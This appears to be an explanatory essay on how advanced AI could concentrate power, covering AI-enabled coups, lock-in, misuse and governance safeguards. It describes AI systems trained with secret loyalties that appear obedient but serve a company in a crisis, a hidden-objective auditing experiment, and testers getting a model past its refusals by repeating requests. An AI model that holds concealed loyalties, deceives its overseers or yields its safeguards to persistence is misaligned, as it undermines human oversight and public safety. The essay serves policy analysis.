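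If voters owned more of the AI industry, more of them would lose money in a war that damaged it. A share of the income might also make people who had lost their jobs less resentful. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found in 2015 that members of Congress whose districts faced more competition from Chinese imports voted for more protectionist trade bills. Workers who lost jobs to AI might blame its American owners, but a politician who depended on those owners for money would have a reason to blame China instead.

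Redistribution can increase a leader's bias. Suppose a leader owns 3% of the country's wealth and would receive 3% of the spoils of war. If a tax cuts his share of the wealth to 1% but leaves his share of the spoils unchanged, his bias rises from 1 to 3, because he has less to lose. Redistribution reduces the danger more reliably when it also changes who profits from conflict or who decides on it. Sanders's proposed fund would do some of this by giving a public commission votes in the leading AI companies. But it would also pay dividends, which would give every American a financial reason to keep the country's lead over China.

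A rival would have little reason to feel safer if the United States were more equal. Selectorate theory implies that a government with a broad base of support fights harder once a war starts, so greater equality might make the United States a more cautious opponent but also a stronger one. Chinese leaders would face the same American data centres and weapons whether the profits from AI went to a few founders or to every American household.

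## Whether preventing a race creates lock-in, and whether spreading AI creates misuse

American households would have to live with those data centres and weapons too. If nobody could remove the few people who commanded them, a monthly payment to every household would not change that. A deal between the United States and China could prevent a race and a war but still end in catastrophe if it left both populations under rulers they could never replace. Spreading AI widely would make that outcome less likely, but it would also make dangerous capabilities available to more people who want to use them.

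### Why rulers have needed other people

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and a general later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers from the building. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours, and Yoon lost office the following April.

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them may refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work, since it would refuse only if its makers had trained it to. A head of government might order engineers to make military AI obey him instead of the law. The leaders of an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems they sold to the army, which would seem to follow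 orders but obey the company in a crisis. Or a small group might keep exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so Davidson and his colleagues reason from what past plotters needed. Making AI obey a leader requires little new science beyond AI that can do a soldier's job, but armies would also have to rely on machines for much of their force. The danger from secret loyalties is harder to judge. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, says these are still basic and easy to detect. It adds that a system with a secret loyalty might pass it on to later systems it helped build. Exclusive access is the most speculative danger because it depends on AI speeding up AI research so much that one group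 gets far ahead.

A plotter might not have to replace a whole army. 80,000 Hours says that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the armed forces stood aside. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where plotters expect resistance, so these cases are weak evidence of how well AI would work against resistance. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours overview, so the two works don't independently support each other.

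### From wealth to political control

A small group could also gain control without any soldiers. 80,000 Hours describes a slower process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does more of the work that people now do, so income moves from workers to the owners of AI and other capital.
2. AI companies come to provide most of the government's revenue.
3. The government then loses little when its citizens are unhealthy, badly educated or angry, and a great deal when an AI company is unhappy.
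4. It increasingly serves the companies, even if elections continue.
5. The people who benefit use their position to keep it.

About half of the world's output currently pays for human labour, so a long general strike would cripple almost any government. If AI did 98% of the work, the same strike would reduce output by 2%, and a government could wait for it to end.

The third and fourth steps are the most doubtful, because politicians who need votes have a reason to look after voters even if those voters pay no taxes. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while most of the Gulf monarchies had no elected government when the oil money arrived and have used that money to stay in power. This suggests that the institutions already in place matter more than where the revenue comes from. But Norway's government still needed workers,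 police and soldiers, and a government with advanced AI might not need them.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes how rivalry between states could speed up the process. In his scenario, governments that fear falling behind exempt AI companies from ordinary law. The companies buy up much of the energy and logistics industries and become partners of the security services. They can then punish a country or a business by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and this part of his argument assumes that advanced AI stays expensive and hard to copy.

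A company would also struggle to dominate its own government. Forethought considers a private company less likely than a state-led project to become a de facto world government, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. If that is right, extreme corporate wealth is more likely to end with officials controlling the AI, perhaps alongside a few executives, than with executives ruling alone, though very few people would be in control either way.

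### How long such a regime could last

Dictatorships usually end because the dictator dies, the population or the army rebels, or a foreign power intervenes. AI could weaken each of these limits. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 people, and most of them did nothing to save the regime when crowds filled the streets. AI could monitor every message and call with fewer people, so a regime would depend less on the loyalty of its staff.

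Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the strongest claim about permanence in *AGI and Lock-in*, first published in 2022. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The founders of a regime could store their goals digitally, along with an AI to interpret them as the founders would have. The regime could keep copies in many places, correct any that changed, and check each new generation of AI against the originals. If it were also stronger than everyone else, no one could overthrow it.

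Copying helps because most of the copies are unlikely to be corrupted at once. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, and the version in most copies is treated as correct. The chance that most copies are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. But this assumes that the copies fail independently, and a flaw in the original design would be in all of them.

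Storing a goal is also much easier than keeping a government in power. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be less than 1 in 1.4 million. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that an institution this stable is technically feasible if the main economic and military powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself, assuming its makers can get AI to pursue the goals they intend. They do not show that anyone is likely to do all this.

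Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". But his doubt is about societies that stay stable for billions of years. A regime could be a catastrophe without lasting nearly that long, since even one that lasted a few centuries would outlive everyone alive when it began.

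### Being paid without having power

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a blog post, argues that if AI made goods extremely cheap, everyone could live well under such a regime as long as a few of the rulers were slightly altruistic. This is plausible if growth is fast enough. If the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, measured by the human needs it could meet, 1% of it would provide about $500,000 for every person alive. That would take 320 years if wealth doubled every 20 years, or 16 years if it doubled every year.

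A commenter on the post objected that many people want power over others more than they want to be kind, so a world that depended on the whims of a few rulers would contain a lot of abuse and only a little charity. Carvalho makes the related point that elites who no longer needed workers would have no selfish reason to support a basic income. Saudi Arabia's government, for instance, already had the money to be more generous, but it announced about $130 billion of extra spending in early 2011, when it was afraid of the uprisings spreading through the Arab world.

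Payments can also shrink in a democracy. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans had no individual claim on the fund, but they could vote for a new governor. Walker gave up his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising bigger dividends. Residents would have had to accept the cut under a government that nobody could remove.

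Redistribution can therefore relieve poverty without preventing lock-in. It may even make lock-in easier, because comfortable people have less reason to resist while they still can.

Those who favour spreading ownership reply that people who own shares in AI companies or their own computing power, unlike people who receive payments, can fund lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns without asking the government for money. Rulers would then face millions of people with the means to oppose them.

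Russia's experience shows two weaknesses in this reply. Widely held assets can end up with a few owners, and even an enormous fortune gives little protection to an owner who does not control the courts or the police. In 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. The richest of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, used part of his fortune to support opposition parties. Police arrested him in 2003, and the state broke up his oil company, Yukos.

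The commenter went further and argued that ordinary people have political power only because they can hurt their rulers. On this view, peasants began to matter when they could shoot a knight, and cheap weapons that favour the attacker are a good thing. History does not support such a strong claim. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament gave all adult men the vote within a week of the start of a general strike. Although the strikers clashed with troops, much of their power came from closing mines and factories. But if AI takes away the power to strike, people would have fewer peaceful ways to pressure rulers. They might be left with the threat of mass destruction, which keeping AI in few hands is meant to prevent.

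### Technologies too dangerous to spread

Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it. They also could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. A few people would have used the method and destroyed many cities.

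Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably solve global problems when national security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

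The number of people who hold a dangerous capability matters a great deal if the hypothesis is right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each independent holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of using it to cause a disaster:

| Holders | Yearly risk with no defence | Yearly risk if defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
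| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Good defences would make it much safer for hundreds of governments and companies to have the capability, but not for everyone with a laptop to have it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is more pessimistic about defence, because a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can choose the kind that is least defended against. It proposes that the United States and China jointly monopolise the most dangerous AI and let everyone else use versions that the two countries have made safe.

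Bostrom concludes that full protection against such inventions would require both constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance. A regime would need the same tools to make itself permanent. Some dangers allow narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

Keeping technology in few hands would not help against every danger Bostrom describes. He also worries about a military technology that makes war more destructive and gives a greater advantage to whoever strikes first. Two states are enough to create this danger, and a joint monopoly would give the technology to the two most likely to use it on each other.

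In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable, saying he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poison, hacking or anything else. He also warns that planning around extreme cases tends to produce bad policy. Hanson is right to ask for data, because Bostrom's thought experiment is not evidence of a trend.

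### What open models have already spread

The best recent evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In mid-2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the strongest open-weight models it had tested performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

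On the institute's 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a longer test, models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through, as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no defenders.

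Safeguards barely slowed the testers. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after they repeated the request a few times. An attempt at the long test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models. People have already downloaded the open models, so nobody can withdraw them.

These results partly answer Hanson, because they show small groups gaining access to a capability that used to require experts, but they do not show that damage is growing. Defenders can use the same models, and AISI describes the months between a closed model's release and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare. AISI measured only cyberattacks, so its figures cannot show how far open models lag in biology, where an attack could kill far more people. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* cites the International AI Safety Report's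 warning that future open models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments.

Developers can make open models somewhat safer before releasing them. AISI, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful material from the training data could be more than ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers release models in stages, opening them further only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. This policy would preserve much of the benefit if the whole world followed it, but a single country following it would mostly delay the spread, since developers elsewhere could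 release similar models.

Open models do less to prevent concentration of power than you might expect from their cost. An attacker may need only one successful run, and $1,000 pays for about 20 attempts with GLM-5.2. Citizens who wanted to match a government running millions of AI systems would need a comparable number of chips, and a few companies and countries control the supply. Downloading a model therefore helps someone who wants to do harm more than it helps a population that wants to stay independent. But open models do stop a single company from cutting everyone else off, and outside researchers can study them.

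### How many powerholders are enough

Advocates of fragmented power argue that a society is safer when no part of it can destroy or dominate the rest. An organism survives the death of any one cell, and a market keeps working when a company fails. These advocates regard nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and superintelligence as versions of the same problem, because each gives a small group enormous power to do harm.

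This agrees with Bostrom's argument more than it appears to. If everyone on Earth owned a bomb that could destroy a city, power would be split among billions of people, but each would still have far too much. Fragmentation protects people only if each holder's power is small compared with everyone else's ability to resist it. Giving more people access to a system that can design a pandemic does not meet that condition.

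Some researchers have tried to estimate how many people should share power over the long-term future. In one simple model, most powerholders have modest wants and do not care what happens in distant galaxies. A few want to use those resources for whatever is truly most valuable, and a few others want them for something incompatible with it. The value of the future is the fraction of the resources that goes to the people with the right aims. If each of these two minorities makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value depends on the number of powerholders as follows. The last column adds a risk that 1 in a million powerholders would destroy everything:

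| Powerholders | Expected share of the best possible future | With 1 destroyer per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Almost all of the gain from spreading power comes from having thousands of powerholders instead of a handful. A coup by a dozen people would therefore be much worse than growing inequality that still left power with a million shareholders.

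The rates in this model are guesses, and the model assumes that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random. A dozen colleagues from one laboratory would be more alike than that, which makes a coup look even worse, but a million wealthy shareholders would also have a lot in common. The last column assumes that a single destroyer could succeed unopposed, which seems unlikely if the others are watching. Regardless of what happens to distant galaxies, someone who thinks people have a right to a say in their own government will want far more than 10,000 powerholders.

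### One state, two states or many holders

Avoiding a race, a war, lock-in and misuse calls for different distributions of power. The comparison below covers three arrangements once they are in place:

| Danger | One dominant state | The United States and China share control | Many states and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Low | Low while each can inspect the other | High |
| War between great powers | Low | Depends on the balance between them | Depends on whether any can gain by striking first |
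| Lock-in | High | High for everyone else, and possibly for their own citizens | Low |
| Misuse by small groups | Low | Low, if they can police everyone else | High, unless defences work |

A single dominant state looks safe on three of the four counts, so some people argue that concentrated power would reduce other risks from AI. The state would have nobody to race or fight, and could keep dangerous systems to itself. But 80,000 Hours replies that the process of becoming dominant could make the race worse, because every competitor would be trying to avoid permanent defeat. Once the state had won, no foreign power could threaten its government or shelter its opponents.

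Fear of a rival can also contribute to economic concentration. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, Washington puts all American AI development under one council because it fears China. A leading company provides the council's AI systems. When the president tries to block that company's merger, the council's models predict that China would overtake the United States, and the attempt quietly ends. Real American companies already cite competition with China to argue against regulation.

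If the United States and China shared control of powerful AI, neither would try to conquer the other, and few actors would hold the technology. But the two governments would have to stop everyone else, including India and the countries of Europe, from building equally powerful AI. They would need to control the chip supply, carry out inspections and sometimes use force. The nuclear powers have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in a similar way, with only partial success. From the 1980s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

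The two governments would also have reasons to protect each other from their own populations. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might let states make permanently binding commitments, and that a state could use these to force others to recognise its regime for ever. Such commitments would solve the bargaining problem that makes preventive war likely, but they could also keep the rulers who signed them in power permanently. If either state found a way to pull ahead in secret, the race between them would resume after they had already eliminated every other competitor.

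The number of states holding power can be a poor guide to how concentrated that power is. Hundreds of millions of people have some influence over two countries whose governments answer to voters, courts and legislatures, but perhaps only two people would if each country's leader commanded a loyal AI army. In the model of moral diversity, a joint monopoly would therefore be almost as bad as a single dictatorship if each side had already concentrated power at home.

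If AI were spread among many powers, none could easily impose permanent rule, and people could leave a badly governed country if another would take them. But ten independent powers form 45 pairs that might fight, and a hundred form 4,950. Spreading powerful weapons among states can also protect bad governments from conquest without making their citizens freer. The blog post in favour of a joint monopoly uses North Korea to show how a weak state can deter a much stronger one. The commenter answered that North Koreans have no equivalent weapon against their own government.

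The choice depends heavily on how good defences become. If vaccines, secure software and drone defences can contain most attacks, many holders look better than a permanent monopoly, because the world could recover from the attacks that got through, while lock-in might allow no recovery. If one attack could kill a large part of humanity and nobody could stop it, a small number of holders would be safer, even with a serious risk of tyranny. Nobody knows which of these is true, and that is a reason to avoid arrangements that would be hard to undo.

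### Votes, deadlines and audits

A government could restrict who builds the most dangerous systems without letting the same people decide everything the systems do. Ownership plans such as Bostrom's already separate profits from votes, but people who hold shares without votes get only money. To reduce the risk of lock-in, an AI project would have to divide the votes too, so that no single person or government could command the systems.

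Forethought favours a coalition of democracies in which each member has a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. The number would be fixed because digital minds could copy themselves. If every mind had a vote, a country of 340 million whose voting population doubled every month would overtake China's 1.4 billion in just over two months.

Forethought would leave authoritarian countries outside the coalition. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people said that rule by a strong leader or by the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AI project. Forethought also points out that going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than 100. But this plan would exclude China, giving it reason to fear the coalition.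 Forethought accepts that outsiders might steal models, cut corners on safety or attack, and wants to offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Those promises would be hard to make credible, for the same reasons as any other promise by a much stronger power.

Formal voting power matters less than the ability to carry out decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could not operate without its staff. If AI did most of the work, the outcome of a similar dispute would depend on whose instructions the AI followed. A voting rule would then need technical enforcement, such as a system that blocked major commands unless several independent people approved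 them.

Time limits have a similar weakness. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and for centuries they stepped down. The limit failed when commanders had armies more loyal to them than to the state. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms.

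Forethought wants any AI project to begin under an interim agreement that expires after a set number of years, because people would design a better permanent system with more thought and help from advanced AI. That is sensible, but by the time the agreement expired, the project would probably be much stronger than when it began. The American government did give up votes in Intelsat, but about three years late, and it still needed its partners. An AI project would be more likely to keep to a deadline if its members still controlled something it needed, such as chips, electricity or the keys to part of the model.

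Outside audits could reduce both the risk of a coup and the risk of losing control of AI, because an auditor who looks for secret loyalties may also find that an AI has developed dangerous aims of its own. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. Auditors would therefore need extensive access, which would make the model easier to steal. They would also face a harder task than the teams in the experiment, because a capable developer would have tried hard to hide what they were looking for.

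The choice of auditor can shift power as well as limit it. If only the American government inspected AI companies, executives would find it harder to seize power but officials would find it easier. 80,000 Hours recommends giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, access to the most capable systems, so that no group has much better AI than its overseers. Chinese and American inspectors would have the strongest reason to look for hidden military instructions in each other's systems. Each government might let the other check a narrow question, such as whether a system accepts orders to launch an attack without human approval, if the equipment prevented inspectors from copying the model.
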